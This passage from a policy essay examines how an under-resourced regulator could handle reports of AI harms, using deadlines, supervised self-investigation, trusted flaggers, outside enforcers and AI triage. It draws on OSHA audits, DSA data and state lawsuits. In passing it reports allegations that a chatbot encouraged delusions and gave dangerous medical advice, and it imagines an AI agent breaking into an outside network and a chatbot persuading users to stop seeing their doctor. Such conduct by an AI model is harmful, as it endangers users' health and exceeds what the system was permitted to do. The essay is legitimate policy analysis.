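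A company should count as meeting the deadline only if it fixes the problem or gives a reason for refusing that someone outside the company can check. If any reply counted, a company could answer on time without fixing anything.

Deadlines can also overwhelm the next tier if every complaint still unresolved at the deadline moves up. A platform that receives 10,000 complaints a month and leaves 5% unresolved would send up 500, but if it stopped resolving complaints, all 10,000 would go to a regulator that might have staff for 300. It would be better to open one case against the platform for missing its deadlines and escalate individual reports only if they are still urgent.

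### Asking companies to investigate themselves

Since January 2015, American employers have had to tell OSHA, the workplace safety agency, within 24 hours when a work accident puts someone in hospital or someone loses a limb, a finger or an eye. OSHA cannot visit them all. It is supposed to inspect the most serious cases itself, including deaths and imminent dangers, and local managers decide how to handle the intermediate ones. In the rest, the employer investigates, fixes the problem and sends OSHA its findings, a process OSHA (2016) calls a Rapid Response Investigation.

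Employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year, according to Claims Journal (2016). OSHA inspected 38% of these cases and left 62% to employers. It inspected 59% of amputations but only 31% of hospitalizations.

David Michaels, who then ran OSHA, explained the reason for the new rule in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016), his evaluation of the programme's first year. Inspectors investigating a death had too often found earlier serious injuries at the same workplace that nobody had told them about. Michaels called each of these injuries a wake-up call that "went unheeded". He considered the programme a success.

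Government auditors were much less impressed. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018) counted 14,834 employer investigations and 10,475 inspections up to April 2017. The auditors then examined a random sample of 100 severe injuries, 63 of which OSHA had left to employers:

- In 50 of the 63 cases, OSHA had not recorded why it let the employer investigate.
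- All 63 employers described the corrections they planned, but in 37 cases OSHA had no evidence that they had made them.
- OSHA closed one case, in which a worker lost a finger, on the day it received the employer's plan.

The auditors estimated that 87% of all employer investigations had at least one of these two faults. They also found 906 cases that OSHA should have inspected under its own rules but had left to employers, nearly all of them under a programme to prevent amputations. OSHA's guidance called for inspections of a random selection of closed cases, but the agency had done none.

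The audit did not measure injuries afterwards, and many employers may have made the repairs that nobody checked. But OSHA conceded in its reply that employers had a legal duty to report an injury and no duty to investigate it or prove that they had removed the danger.

Many employers did not report at all. Michaels thought perhaps half or more of severe injuries went unreported, partly because employers saw little risk in staying silent. In a Massachusetts study the auditors cite, employers reported only 38 of 120 serious amputations.

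Having the developer investigate reports is still attractive for AI because the developer has the logs and the engineers. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 hours for 100 reports of faults, and a full investigation takes 40 hours. It can investigate 25 and ignore 75. Or it could give every report some attention by investigating the 15 most serious itself, spending four hours reviewing the developer's findings in each of the other 85, and using the last 60 hours for six surprise checks of ten hours each.

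With six checks among 85 cases, a developer that submits a false account has about a 7% chance of being checked. If the lie saves it $100,000, the penalty for lying has to exceed about $1.4 million to deter it. The regulator can easily raise that chance for some faults, because it can test a chatbot without visiting the developer. If a model gave a wrong drug dose, the regulator could ask it the same 200 medical questions before and after the repair. This works less well when the evidence exists only in the developer's logs, as with an agent that broke into an outside network, so cases like that belong among the 15.

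### Vetted reporters

A vetted reporter is an organisation that has shown it can identify harmful material accurately, so its notices get priority. The trusted flaggers under the EU's Digital Services Act are the main example. National regulators approve them for particular subjects, such as child protection or fraud, and can withdraw that status if their notices are poor. Platforms still decide what to remove.

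The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed about 70 trusted flaggers by April 2026, including children's charities, consumer groups, anti-piracy firms and a few public bodies, such as Ireland's central bank. Platforms and others also run voluntary schemes. A study for the Commission found 47 of these schemes, according to Radel-Cormann's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (2026).

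The French children's helpline e-Enfance says it sends more notices to social media platforms than any other trusted flagger in Europe. e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) gives the results by platform:

| Platform | Notices | Removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TikTok** | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| **Telegram** | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| **Instagram** | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| **Snapchat** | 227 | 97 | 43% |
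| **YouTube** | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| **X** | 65 | 15 | 23% |

X answered every notice but removed fewer than a quarter of the items. A good reporting system doesn't guarantee removal either. Instagram's owner, Meta, has a dedicated portal where flaggers can track their notices. Telegram has only a special address or form, yet it removed a larger share.

These rates do not measure accuracy, because a platform that leaves an item online may have ignored a correct notice or rejected a mistaken one. An independent lawyer would have to review a sample of the refusals to tell which, and the regulator could then correct the flagger or the platform.

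e-Enfance spends 60 to 75 minutes on each report, so at these removal rates it works about an hour and a half for each removal on TikTok and four to five hours for each one on X. More than half of its removal requests in 2025 concerned private messaging services, where the priority rule does not apply.

Flaggers get no extra money for this work. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed people at seven of these organisations, who described a growing workload on the same budget. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Another, which used to report to Meta by email, could send only 20 links at a time. The seven volunteered from a pool of 46 and may not be typical, but a scheme that depends on unpaid work is likely to lose the smaller charities first.

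Sekwenz and colleagues also point out that only some causes will gain a flagger. Flaggers may use their status only for the subjects their regulator has approved. A children's charity can report the schoolgirl's image, but people who depend on a companion chatbot may have no organisation to report on their behalf. If a platform hires no more reviewers, giving some notices priority also delays the others.

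The trusted flagger scheme is too narrow for AI harms. A flagger can get an AI-generated image removed from a platform, but has no similar priority with the developer whose model made it. Regulators could extend the scheme by approving flaggers to report directly to developers. Hospitals could report dangerous medical advice, for example, and security teams could report intrusions by AI agents. Regulators should pay flaggers from a levy on the industry, because flaggers must stay independent of the platforms they report to.

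### Recruiting other enforcers

Braithwaite developed networked escalation for regulators in poor countries that cannot afford the top of his pyramid. It lets a weak regulator increase the pressure on a company at each step without adding staff. The regulator first relies on the company to regulate itself. If that fails, the regulator recruits a couple of outside bodies, such as a campaign group and a professional association. If the company still resists, the regulator recruits more, including foreign regulators.

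An AI regulator could start by asking a nudify app to block fake nudes of real people. If the owner refused, the regulator could bring in the app stores and the payment company, then the hosting provider and regulators abroad. A single well-chosen partner can be enough. The largest site for sexual deepfakes closed after one service provider cut it off.

Braithwaite adds a way to recruit people inside the company, the *qui tam* suit, in which a whistleblower sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. Under the American False Claims Act, which mainly covers fraud against the government, the whistleblower must first offer the case to the Justice Department. If the department takes the case and wins, the whistleblower gets 15% to 25%. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone and gets about 30% for winning. These suits recovered more than $12 billion between 1986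 and 2003.

The department's right to take a case first discourages weak claims, because a lawyer will hesitate to pursue one that the government has turned down. Medieval England paid informers half the penalty because the state was too weak to enforce its own laws, but it had no such filter, and abuse eventually discredited the practice.

American lawsuits against OpenAI partly test both ideas. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide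 rules. Private plaintiffs, including the Tumbler Ridge families, are also suing.

The lawsuits show that outside enforcers can bring powers and lawyers that a small AI office lacks. These enforcers can also address harms that the reporting laws miss, such as delusions or dependence spread across many users, because a claim that a company misled its customers does not depend on a single catastrophic incident.

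But this is not quite Braithwaite's networked escalation, in which someone decides when to add or remove pressure and the company can stop the process by reforming. Nine states with separate demands cannot easily offer OpenAI a single way to end the pressure. If it settles with Florida, it still has eight cases to fight. A lead state or regulator would have to negotiate for the group, and the October suits are too recent to show whether one will.

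The states are suing as public enforcers and the families for their own losses, so these aren't whistleblower suits either, in which an insider sues for a share of a public penalty. If the American shares were applied to AI fines, the rewards would vary widely. A quarter of a €300 million EU fine would be €75 million, while a quarter of California's $1 million maximum would be $250,000, which is less than a senior engineer could lose by being fired.

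Paying employees a share of the penalty can also reward them for delay. If the fine grows with the damage, an employee who waits six months may earn more than one who reports a fault at once. The law could reduce the share for every month of avoidable delay. Whatever the share, lawsuits come too late to help the schoolgirl, and victims who sue may have to give up a great deal of privacy.

Private suits can still help a regulator that has no sanction between a warning and a drastic penalty. Scott calls this arrangement a "broken pyramid". Ireland's consumer law fills the gap with compliance notices, written undertakings and fixed payments, and also lets consumers sue for damages.

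### Letting AI sort the reports

The most obvious way to handle a backlog is to have software read every report on arrival. Trusted flaggers already use AI tools to scan platforms and list content that may be illegal, but those Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed said people still had to review the output.

Published accuracy figures need careful reading. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that checks a text against written rules. In OpenAI's own test, which applied several sets of rules at once, the larger version got all of them right for about 46% of texts. That figure understates its accuracy on any single set of rules. If there were five sets and the errors were independent, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would get all five right for only 47% of texts. More recent models may well do better, but a regulator still needs to know which reports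 the software gets wrong.

Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 reports a month, of which 100 are urgent. Software that marked nothing as urgent would be 99% accurate but would miss all 100. Good software might find 92 of them and wrongly mark 495 (5%) of the others as urgent. Staff would then read 587 reports instead of 10,000. At 15 minutes each, that takes 147 hours instead of 2,500.

Now suppose that 90 of the urgent reports describe familiar harms and ten describe something new, such as a chatbot that persuades users to stop seeing their doctor. The sorter finds 89 of the familiar ones and three of the new ones. It still finds 92% of urgent reports overall, but that figure alone doesn't show that it misses 70% of those about the new harm.

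Random checks help less here than with a small caseload. Eight urgent reports remain among 9,413 that the software ranked low. If staff read 300 of those at random, which takes 75 hours, they have less than a one in four chance of finding any of the eight. They would probably do better to read the reports that least resemble earlier ones and to watch for a sudden rise in mentions of any unusual word or product name. A small random sample is still worth keeping because it can reveal mistakes that the other two methods share.

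Simple questions can partly sort reports before any AI is involved. FLARE-AI asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question sends the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Reporters can get these answers wrong or exaggerate, but staff can see exactly why a report went where it did.

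People will also learn to word their reports so that the software ranks them higher. If the word "suicide" moves a report to the top, credit repair firms and similar businesses will use it. It is safest to let software raise a report's priority or group it with similar ones, but never close it. If software closed a misfiled report about an attack plan, no one would read it.

### Comparing the five

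| Device | Whose capacity it uses | What it can cost victims | Does a credible threat remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatic deadlines** | The company's, until time runs out | Harm that continues until the deadline | Only if the next tier can take the cases that move up |
| **Supervised self-investigation** | The company's | Dependence on the company's account of what happened | Only if the regulator checks some cases and punishes false findings |
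| **Vetted reporters** | Charities, trade bodies and some public bodies | A longer wait for people without a flagger | Not from the flagger, which cannot punish anyone |
| **Outside enforcers** | Other agencies, private lawyers and insiders | Years of delay and some loss of privacy | Yes, though nobody may be able to call it off |
| **AI sorting** | Software, with human reviewers | An unread report if the harm is unfamiliar | Not by itself, but it frees staff who could provide one |

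Deadlines and AI sorting are the easiest to introduce together. Software can record when a report arrived and escalate it on schedule, while reviewers read anything that looks urgent. Self-investigation suits faults that only the developer can trace. Vetted reporters are more useful for harms that victims find hard to document, and outside enforcers are most useful against a company that has ignored everyone else.

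Of the five devices, only outside enforcers directly add much power to punish. The other four save time, and their effect on companies depends on how the regulator uses it. In the sorting example, the software saves more than 2,300 hours a month. If a manager used all of them to answer routine complaints, companies would have no more to fear than before. If the regulator instead put a quarter of them, nearly 600 hours, into one hard case at a time, it could create the threat that deadlines and self-investigation need. Dynamic concentration could then move that threat from company to company.
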